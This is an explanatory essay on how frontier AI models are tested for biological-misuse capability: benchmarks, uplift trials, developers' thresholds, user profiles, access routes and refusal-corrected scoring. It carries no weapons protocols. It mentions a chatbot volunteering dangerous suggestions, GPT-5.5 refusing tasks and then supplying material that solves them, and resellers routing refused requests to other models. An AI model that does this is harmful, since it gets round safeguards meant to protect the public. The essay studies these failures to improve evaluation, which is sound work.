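# Realistic and timely biological-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

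## What biological-capability evaluations measure and what they decide

A biological-capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, biological work that someone could misuse. The models tested are mostly frontier large language models (LLMs), the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do outside bodies such as the non-profit SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and Britain's AI Security Institute, though not always before release. The results help determine which safeguards a model gets (trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, vetting of users) and who may use it.

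Biological attacks are very rare, and one common explanation is that the people who want to commit them seldom have the training or the resources. Few people who do have the training want to commit an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest such attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. A model that supplied expertise on demand could provide some of the skill that would-be attackers lack. Nobody yet knows how much, and the evaluations are an attempt to find out.

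### From intention to harm

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the path to a biological attack into choosing what to attempt (ideation), designing the agent, acquiring materials and equipment, building the agent, releasing it, and possibly amplifying the effects. An attacker can fail at any stage. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, but bungled its release on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Most evaluations nonetheless concentrate on the laboratory stages, and researchers understand the operational side less well, as Transformer reports.

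In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates the odds of completing a chain like this. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is $0.5^7$, or about 0.8%, so help with a few steps leaves the total low. If a model raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the total would still be small, at about 4.6%, but nearly six times what it was. The calculation also assumes that each step is attempted only once, whereas an attacker with time and materials can repeat a failed step.

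Language models most obviously supply information, but attackers may not lack it, since many protocols are already public. Carrying out a protocol takes what Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, call somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing the work and is hard to put into words. It also takes the ability to see why an experiment failed and what to change next time, which nobody gets from a textbook alone, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with Los Alamos staff who had no experience in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials, accordingly defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skill to the point of competence.

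Researchers disagree about how much weight to give hands-on laboratory skill. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists do not seem to rate it far above other obstacles, such as getting access to a well-equipped laboratory. SecureBio and RAND researchers have since reviewed participants' chat transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, they found that the models often gave wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If that is right, part of the barrier could fall as the models' answers improve, even if users' hands-on skill does not.

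### Four kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and evaluators score every model the same way. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model gets a description of a virology experiment that is going wrong and has to identify the factors worth changing, as Cai explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025). The test has 322 questions, and the three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%. Running benchmarks on a new model takes days, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Building one is more expensive, at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, though METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broad set of questions on practical biology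 research.

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they leave out the user. Hindustan Times cites a study in which biology novices using LLMs scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but much of the models' ability doesn't seem to reach the user.

An agentic test has the model work through a multi-step task with tools such as code, search or biological software. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, models write scripts or protocols for single biological tasks. Cai reports that models that do not refuse can match the median human expert. His team tried some of the protocols in a wet lab, and they worked. This is better evidence than a quiz score that a model can do part of the work itself, though it covers only work done at a computer.

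Expert red-teaming is open-ended probing by specialists who judge how useful the model's help would be. It can reveal things that nobody thought to write a question about. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that one chatbot gave David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, dangerous suggestions he had not asked for. The developer then added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Red-teaming cannot settle that argument, because it has no comparison group and the experts judging the answers would already know how to use them. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated tests, manual probing and expert review together take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a level of concern. Agentic tests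 and red-teaming generally have to fit into that window.

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet or other ordinary resources. Developers sometimes include a small written trial, in which participants produce a plan or a set of answers, in a pre-release assessment. A large laboratory trial that METR describes, by contrast, ran for eight weeks, occupied four people full-time for over a year and cost $1.9 million. Trials of this kind are the only tests that directly measure what the model adds to what a person can do in the lab. They can still miss an effect. SecureBio warns that if a trial has too few participants, is too short or recruits the wrong sort of participant, readers may take its result to mean "no risk" even though it could not have detected the risk.

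### From a score to a decision

Developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Someone then has to judge whether a collection of test results means that a model has reached a threshold, because no score triggers the safeguards by itself. The usual biological threshold concerns whether a model can significantly help people with only basic technical training.

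The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers reach that judgement. They tend to start with a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model's scores with those of a model already assessed. The new model passes if it is broadly weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that safeguards made safe and has similar safeguards itself. If the new model is stronger than every reference model and close to the threshold, testers instead look for specific bottlenecks, which are abilities that experts think an attacker would get stuck without. If the model overcomes every bottleneck that anyone can identify, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or run an uplift trial, which simulates a long stretch of the scenario with real participants. Designated managers, often separate from the testing team, then decide whether to release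 the model and accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, although it never concluded that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Its policy at the time also required them for any model that it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed under the lower standard of protection. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and decided that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It therefore released the model with filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related content in real time, and with tighter security around the weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model. *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that Anthropic might remove these measures if further testing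 showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

Under that policy, doubt was enough to bring in the safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes a similar case from 2026. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models met its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it introduced protective measures in response to both findings. Outside testers have less influence over these decisions. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that testers' access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the testing, and that nothing obliges a developer to act on their findings.

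### Ruling a danger out and showing that it exists

A model that does badly on biology benchmarks probably adds little risk, but Ho and Berg argue that the implication of a good result is highly ambiguous. The tested ability is at best a necessary condition for adding risk. For example, a model must be able to troubleshoot an experiment to coach somebody through one, but a model with that ability may still fail its user at every other stage. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* observes that even wet-lab studies have this limitation, because sceptics could still credibly object to a positive result, for instance on the grounds that the organisers had supplied the laboratory and the materials.

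Ruling out a dangerous capability is the easier of the two, but it can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose the worrying level is a success rate of $p_0$ per attempt, and evaluators see no success in $n$ independent attempts. If the true rate were $p_0$ or higher, the probability of this result would be at most $(1-p_0)^n$. Getting this probability below 5% takes roughly $3/p_0$ attempts (299 for a rate of 1%, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%). *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats negative claims as a one-sided hypothesis test of this sort, and finds that current practice rarely supplies negative evidence that rigorous. Red-teaming with a handful of experts seems unlikely to supply it.

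The attempts also have to be good. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, and a determined user may do more of this than the evaluators did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability. SecureBio still defends them as evidence for ruling out capabilities. The two positions are closer than they sound if a negative result applies only to the configuration tested, meaning one version of a model with particular safeguards, tools, reasoning settings and budget. The result may no longer hold if the tools change.

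Wrongly restricting a model means refusals for legitimate scientists and may slow drug discovery. That harm is real but recoverable, whereas wrongly clearing a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers therefore have good reason to act before anyone has shown that the danger exists.

The balance between these kinds of evidence has shifted quickly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with human participants from 2023 and 2024 that dealt with planning and finding information on paper. At that time, low benchmark scores could still be reassuring. In 2025 models outscored experts. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer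 rule out that their models could help novices. The wet-lab studies that Hong and colleagues cite from 2025 were tiny or short. Larger trials appeared in 2026, including their own laboratory trial of 153 novices, which found no significant gain from LLMs in completing the core tasks.

### Realism, access and speed

An evaluation used to guide a release has to resemble real use. Benchmark questions often don't, because specialists write them in technical language, yet readers take the scores as a forecast of what a beginner could do. Beginners may not know which question to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

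A score such as 60% also needs to be reported with a user profile (the skill, resources, team and time of the person the test represents) and an access assumption (the model version, tools and safeguards that person is assumed to have). The user profile matters because the same answer could be worthless to a virologist and decisive for a student. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats every actor as starting with some of the capabilities they need, so what matters is which missing ones the model adds.

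The result also has to be recent enough to apply to the model people are using. Even when the model stays the same, users find better prompts and build new tools in the months after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat some results as valid only for a limited time.

The demands for realism and timeliness conflict. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was realistic because beginners worked at real benches, on their own, for eight weeks. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so anyone who used it then to assess a new model had results only for the previous summer's models. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial, and notes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

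To keep the trial current, the organisers let participants switch freely among models from three companies, without safety classifiers (the filters that screen for dangerous content), and gave them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August. This brought the trial closer to what a user could access at the time, but the result applies to a changing mixture of models, not to any single version.

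## Specifying the user whose abilities the evaluation is about

Evaluators should write the user profile before they test anything, because it determines who takes part, what equipment they get, how long they work and how many attempts count. If they write it afterwards, they can fit it to the results. Researchers in medicine and economics guard against this with pre-analysis plans, in which they commit to a design before they see the data. Zhang (2026) proposes a similar commitment for AI misuse evaluations in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang notes that two developers can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different things about what the attacker could already do. Nobody can then properly compare their results, and the mismatch may not be visible.

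### Six attributes of a user

Zhang describes a potential attacker by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. To build a profile, the evaluator chooses one tier for each attribute, or a range of tiers when unsure.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts in an existing interface. Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model. Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models. Expert: changes a model's weights. Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible. |
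| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed. Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols. Educated: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach. Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots work independently. Authoritative: has intuitive mastery. |
| Organizational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who do everything. Group: about 4 to 12 under informal leadership. Specialized: 12 to 30 with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100 under central command. Institutional: 100 or more, with formal knowledge management. |
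| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: access to restricted resources, such as a university laboratory. Dedicated: their own purpose-built facilities. Extensive: large facilities that they can sustain. |
| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000. Low: up to $50,000. Moderate: up to $1 million. High: up to $10 million. Substantial: more than that. |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under a day. Expedient: up to a week. Deliberate: up to a month. Sustained: up to six months. Enduring: longer. |

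The money and time tiers come from records of past attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. In an American dataset, one plot in five took ten days or less to plan, and 98% were over within three years. Zhang treats such figures as proxies, but they are rough ones for biology, and the top time tier groups a seven-month project with a programme of several years.

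Each user attribute changes the test. The user's technical sophistication determines how much elicitation testers should do. They can stop at prompting if the user only writes prompts, but should also try further training if the user can change the weights. Prior knowledge determines which steps testers should supply. A microbiologist doesn't need a model's help with routine work, so a test that ends when the model fails at a routine step will understate what the microbiologist and the model could do together. A test with one participant in one sitting cannot represent an organised group, which can divide the work and return to it over many sessions. Organisers also assume an infrastructure tier when they supply software and a laboratory, whether or not they state it.

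A user's money and time affect how many attempts they can make. Zhang asks whether testers should count a success in five tries or in a hundred. If a model succeeds 3% of the time, five independent tries give a 14% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 95%. The 95% figure applies only to a user who can pay for a hundred tries and recognise a successful one.

The table allows $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ profiles, so evaluators have to choose a few. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and a shared university laboratory. He concludes that this person needs little factual help. Evaluators should therefore favour agentic planning tasks over knowledge questions, and recruit people at PhD or postdoctoral level rather than second-year undergraduates.

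The example also shows how easy it is to make a mistake in a profile. Zhang puts the researcher in the Intermediate tier for technical sophistication, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which sounds like Basic. The difference matters because an Intermediate user can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and no developer can monitor or filter what that model does.

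### The users in developers' policies

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia contained none. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", G42 to an "individual with only introductory biology experience", and Microsoft to a medium-skilled actor with, for example, a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). Meta distinguishes small cells of low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. For cyberattacks, Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, which is the most detailed description of any attacker in the policies. None of the CBRN descriptions gives a number of months or dollars.

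Even the definition of "novice" varies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines novices as having less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home, which puts them below the STEM graduates in several companies' policies. Google specifies actors' resources but not their knowledge, so a virologist with a PhD who works alone and has little money fits its category of "low to medium resourced actors" despite not being a novice.

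According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 is about novel weapons and more capable people, and the April 2026 policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. Anthropic has since rewritten CB-2. A model used to reach the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, and now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification and not a substantive revision.

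The change in the threshold's wording looks substantive. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but says that they do not meet the new threshold. A model that lets a team of specialists work twice as fast has helped them significantly without replacing any of them. The same test result for the same user could therefore lead to a different decision under the new wording.

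OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates its levels by the user's knowledge. In the April 2025 version, which Zhang quotes, the High level refers to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" and the Critical level refers to "an expert".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two capability levels for CBRN weapons, which differ in the severity of harm but both concern "low to medium resourced actors". A model reaches the critical level if it gives these actors enough uplift, compared with a world without generative AI, to add expected harm on a severe scale. The lower level, introduced in April 2026, applies when the added expected harm is significant but not severe. Neither level covers well-funded specialists. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind based its threat scenarios on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's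 judgement, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. It had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which limit how far the model can stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) reached the same verdict on the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests of its chemical and biological abilities, without human experts or participants. The claim that Haiku 5.5 could help someone with a basic technical background is therefore a precaution that Anthropic did not test with such people.

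The evidence on CB-2 has a different problem. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 evidence depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from 28 May 2026.

Anthropic's *Announcements* gives 9 November 2026 as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model offered to two sets of users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable is broadly available and blocks most biology research tasks, while organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for the life sciences. These restrictions change who the user is. Most people who pass the checks will presumably be trained scientists at institutions, who are much closer to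 the CB-2 profile than to the CB-1 profile. The restrictions don't show which threshold a model has reached, because Opus 5.5 also has the broader biological safeguards but has not met CB-2.

The doubts about novices that led OpenAI and Google to add precautions in 2025 correspond to OpenAI's High level and Google's critical one.

### One score, two users

Recent models working alone score about 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test. What this implies depends on who has the model.

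In Zhang's terms, a novice using a frontier model could be a science graduate who can follow a protocol (Aware), uses an ordinary chatbot (Basic), works alone (Siloed) with public resources (General), and has a few thousand dollars (Low) and two months (Sustained). Ten specialists using the same model with their own laboratory, $2 million and a year would be classed as Skilled, Advanced, Group, Dedicated, High and Enduring.

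Suppose 60% is also the chance that one suggestion from the model fixes a laboratory problem, and that a project runs into seven such problems. The novice has the time and materials to try one suggestion per problem, so the chance of solving all seven is $0.6^7$, or about 3%. The team can try three suggestions per problem. Its chance of solving each one is $1-0.4^3$, or 93.6%, and its chance of solving all seven is about 63%. This calculation treats the three suggestions as independent, although the model may well repeat the same mistake, and it leaves out everything the specialists could solve by themselves. Both users get equally good suggestions, so the gap comes entirely from how many each can try.

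The score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, so a developer can't rule out help to a novice by arguing that the model knows too little. But the novice might still fail, because he would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it about as well as the specialists who wrote the questions. Novices who took the same test with LLMs did far worse than the models do alone.

The conclusion that the model would be useful in practice is better supported for the team, because its members can describe a fault, discard bad answers and test the rest. But they might have solved most of the problems without the model, just more slowly. The score is also weak evidence about CB-2, because troubleshooting an existing method is very different from developing a new weapon.

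A low score would be easier to interpret for the novice than for the specialists. If the model got 10%, a novice who depended on it for this knowledge would gain little, which could somewhat reassure a developer. The specialists could still use the model to read papers, write code and analyse data, none of which the test measures.

### Novices or experts

The case for studying novices is mostly about numbers. One can write the extra harm from a model as

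$$\Delta H=\sum_g N_g\,a_g\,(q_g-p_g)\,h_g,$$

where, for each group of users $g$, $N_g$ is the number of people, $a_g$ the fraction who attempt an attack, $p_g$ and $q_g$ their chances of success without and with the model, and $h_g$ the harm from a successful attack. Suppose there are a hundred times as many novices as experts, and the two groups are equally inclined to attack and equally destructive. Then a gain of 0.05 percentage points for novices adds as much harm as a gain of 5 points for experts. Novices also start with the least, so they have the most to gain. Google expects low to medium resourced actors to get the most uplift, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may get less relative uplift because they are already capable.

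Advocates of studying experts can reply that a large $N_g$ is irrelevant if $q_g-p_g$ is close to zero, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not find a significant gain for novices. Experts lack less of the necessary knowledge and skill, so even an imperfect model might be enough to help them. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting support and are still held back by physical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and facilities and turn information into operational capacity. Small improvements for a state programme could also matter more in absolute terms. Developers have become more concerned about such users too. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs".

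The claim that models will enable experts before novices clearly holds only when both attempt the same task. Developers lost confidence that they could rule this out for novices first, in 2025, but the thresholds for the two groups cover different tasks. A novice copying a known weapon may need less help from a model than an expert developing a new one.

Defenders of novice studies also argue that experts could already do much of this without a model and almost never have. That suggests a very small $a_g$ for experts, but it doesn't show that $a_g is larger for novices. The trial's null result can't show that novices still gain nothing, because the trial tested models from mid-2025. Nobody has good estimates of $a_g$ for either group, and without them we can conclude little more from the general argument.

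How the developer plans to release the model seems a better guide to which users to study. Anyone can use a public chatbot, so novices make up most of the potential attackers, and a study of specialists alone would miss them. Vetting users excludes most novices and leaves trained people, a few of whom may be lying about their purpose, so a trial with undergraduates is nearly irrelevant to a vetted release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, so vetting also does little about them. The paper recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each user group, and that they measure planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. This is sensible but expensive, and most evaluators will probably have to choose one or two groups.

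### Who has been using the models

Developers can check their user profiles against the people they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes five biological cases. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence of this kind before. If that is right, OpenAI and Google had published nothing comparable at the time. Account bans can only test a profile if the company describes whom it banned.

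All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In one, dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, used Claude through a platform that resold access. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application there for work, at a military research institute, that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning avian influenza experiments. The filters confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mostly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. The filters let most of that work through by design, because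 Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

These people look very different from the CB-1 user. They have specialist knowledge and institutional backing, at least some appear to have laboratories and dangerous samples, and they wanted help with study design, data analysis and writing. An evaluation of what Claude does for them would need to give scientists tasks of that sort, rather than test how well Claude coaches a beginner at the bench.

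The cases don't establish that experts are the more common threat, however, because Anthropic chose them as notable and novel examples, not typical ones. A novice whom the model refused at the first question would not make a notable case. Anthropic also swept 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but a search among research institutions is bound to find scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from regions where it offers no service, which is weak evidence that the users were trying to build a weapon.

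The disclosure does undermine the assumption that skilled people have no use for these models. It also raises a difficulty for any profile of a single person. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. An innocent scientist may be working for a harmful programme, so the profile should describe the programme's money, facilities and time as well as the scientist's own. The same problem arises in rating technical sophistication. Some of the scientists may have known little about AI, but resellers gave them covert access to Claude, and the chikungunya platform could pass refused requests to another company's model. A profile that rated only the scientist would put such a user in the Basic tier and get the access assumption wrong.

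## Specifying the version of the model that the user can reach

The chikungunya platform could switch to another company's model when Claude refused, so testing Claude alone would miss part of the help available to the virologists using it. Testing Claude with its filters off would measure a version they did not have access to. The access assumption should specify which models the user can reach, and with which filters, before testing starts so that the testers can choose a matching configuration.

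### Five ways to reach the same model

Zhang places access on a spectrum that runs from a company's internal use, through hosted products, to weights that anyone can download. The configuration worth testing depends on where the model sits on this spectrum. A developer that hosts its model can update the filters, monitor its use, cut off an account or shut everything down, but it loses all of these powers when it publishes the weights.

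| Route | Configuration to test | What the result then means |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | The product as sold, with its refusals, filters and built-in tools | What an ordinary user can get |
| Programming interface (API) | The same model with the tools and software that a customer could attach | What a user who can build things around the model can get |
| Trusted access | The version that vetted customers receive, with its lighter safeguards | What an approved user can get, or anyone using an approved account |
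| Internal use | The least restricted version that staff can run, with the company's own tools and budget | What an employee could do, or someone who stole the model |
| Downloadable weights | A version that the testers have modified as far as the assumed user could | What anyone with that skill and money can do from then on |

Even in public chat, the model named on the screen may not be the one that answers. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's Fable falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for most requests about biology and chemistry. A benchmark score for Fable's own weights is therefore a poor guide to what the public gets, though it is a better guide to what vetted users get, since Anthropic offers them the same underlying model under the name Mythos. Testers who want to measure what the public can reach should send their questions through the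 product itself, record which model answered each one, and count how many risky requests still reached the stronger model.

An API lets customers attach their own tools and run thousands of requests automatically. Meta has evaluated its Muse Spark models separately as the form of access changed. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the original model. The later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a variant, on which Meta ran a smaller set of tests, picking those most relevant to how people would use it. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* followed when outside developers gained access through an API with tool calling. Meta updated the model at the same time, so a change in scores between the first report and the last could come from the new model or the new tools.

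Internal use gets less attention. Developers keep versions without trained refusals for their own testing, and some people outside the core staff may also use models with fewer safeguards. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. An evaluation of the public chat version does not apply to any of these people, or to a thief who copies the weights and could then do whatever someone who downloads an open-weight model can.

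### What the model can do and what a user can get

People often confuse what a model can do without its safeguards with what a user can get from the product as sold, and the two can differ greatly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on written questions about biological threats. The version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the same model scored above the human experts. Part of the gain came from new biological skill and part from the lost refusals, but the zero clearly didn't measure the model's ability.

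A developer needs to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, and what users can get from it with safeguards to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. If the developer tests only the product, it may mistake a refusal for a lack of capability. If outsiders see only the score without safeguards, they may think that anyone with an account can get the same help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* separates the deployment environment from the source of the threat and from the enabling capability, and it measures both hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse.

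SecureBio's published principles commit it to testing snapshots (saved versions of a model) as close as possible to the deployed configuration. They also commit it to requesting snapshots without filters or safety training, though developers can decline. SecureBio discloses which configurations it had for each test and says publicly if its access was insufficient.

### Counting refused questions

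Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 35 and answers 45 correctly. Its raw score, which counts refusals as failures, is 45%. Its refusal-corrected score, which excludes the refused questions, is $45/65$, or 69%. The model's true ability, meaning the score it would get if it attempted every question, may differ from both. It could be anywhere from 45%, if the model would have failed all 35 refused questions, to 80%, if it would have answered them all correctly.

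More generally, let $c$ be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, $r$ the share it refuses, and $q$ the accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. Its true score is

$$T=c+rq,\qquad c\le T\le c+r.$$

The width of the range is the refusal rate. The refusal-corrected score, $c/(1-r)$, equals $T$ if the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others. In the example, a $q$ of 30% gives a true score of 55.5%, and a $q$ of 90% gives 76.5%.

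There is little reason to expect the two groups of questions to be alike, because models refuse questions that look dangerous rather than a random sample. The refused questions may be harder than the rest, since they concern specialised work that few people have written about. The developer may also have removed some of the relevant material from the training data, which would lower $q$ further. But alarming questions can also be easy. A model might refuse to state a notorious pathogen's basic properties, which any textbook covers, and struggle with an innocuous question about a failed experiment.

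Repeated runs can narrow the range. If a model refuses a question in four runs out of ten, the other six still give some evidence of whether it can answer. Only the questions it refuses every time give no such evidence. Evaluators should count refusals by question as well as by run, because a 35% refusal rate could mean that the model always refuses about a third of the questions or that it occasionally refuses most of them, and the second case is much easier to correct for.

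### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters on biological content but had not removed the refusals it had trained into the model. The scores are therefore a lower bound on what the model could do without safeguards, and roughly an upper bound on what someone could get from the same snapshot with the filters on, using the same prompts and tools.

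SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks on the later snapshot at its highest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's score | Share refused | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
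| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the tests, apart from one who answered only two questions on World-Class Biology. SecureBio had not seen a higher VCT score from any model. Hindustan Times cited scores of 55% to 61% for recent models, but these may come from the text-only part of the test or some other set-up. This uncertainty is a good reason to publish the configuration with the score.

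GPT-5.5 answered almost everything, so the first three results are easy to interpret. Its rank on World-Class Biology is much less certain. GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score there was 57.2%, but with 16% of its answers missing, its raw score would be about 48% and its true ability could be anywhere from 48% to 64%. GPT-5.5's range is only about five points wide and falls entirely within GPT-5.4's, so either model could be better. Opus 4's lead on the pathogen test is even less reliable, because it is based on under a tenth of the answers. On its charts, SecureBio fades the points for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90%.

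The agentic tests gave weaker evidence. On ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biological tasks, GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any. On one task, it partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts, though it usually still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts.

ABLE, which has nine tasks in a dual-use protein-design workflow, was worse affected. GPT-5.5 refused often on most of the tasks, and on the planning task it made a refusal statement in every run. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio found performance similar to that of other frontier models, but considered the remaining data too limited for firm conclusions. Suppose a model refuses 16 of 20 runs and succeeds in three of the other four. Its refusal-corrected score is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval for the four answered runs is about 19% to 99%. If the refused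 runs are counted as unknown, the success rate across all 20 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. More runs would reduce the statistical error, but would not reveal what the model could do when it refuses.

The refusals were also hard to classify. GPT-5.5 would decline a task, offer a safer alternative, and then sometimes provide material that solved part or all of the original task. SecureBio excluded every run with a refusal statement from the corrected score, even if the model went on to earn points. Because some of these runs did earn points, raw accuracy on several tasks was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. A refusal protects no one if the model then helps, so evaluators measuring what a user can get should grade the whole response regardless of any refusal statement.

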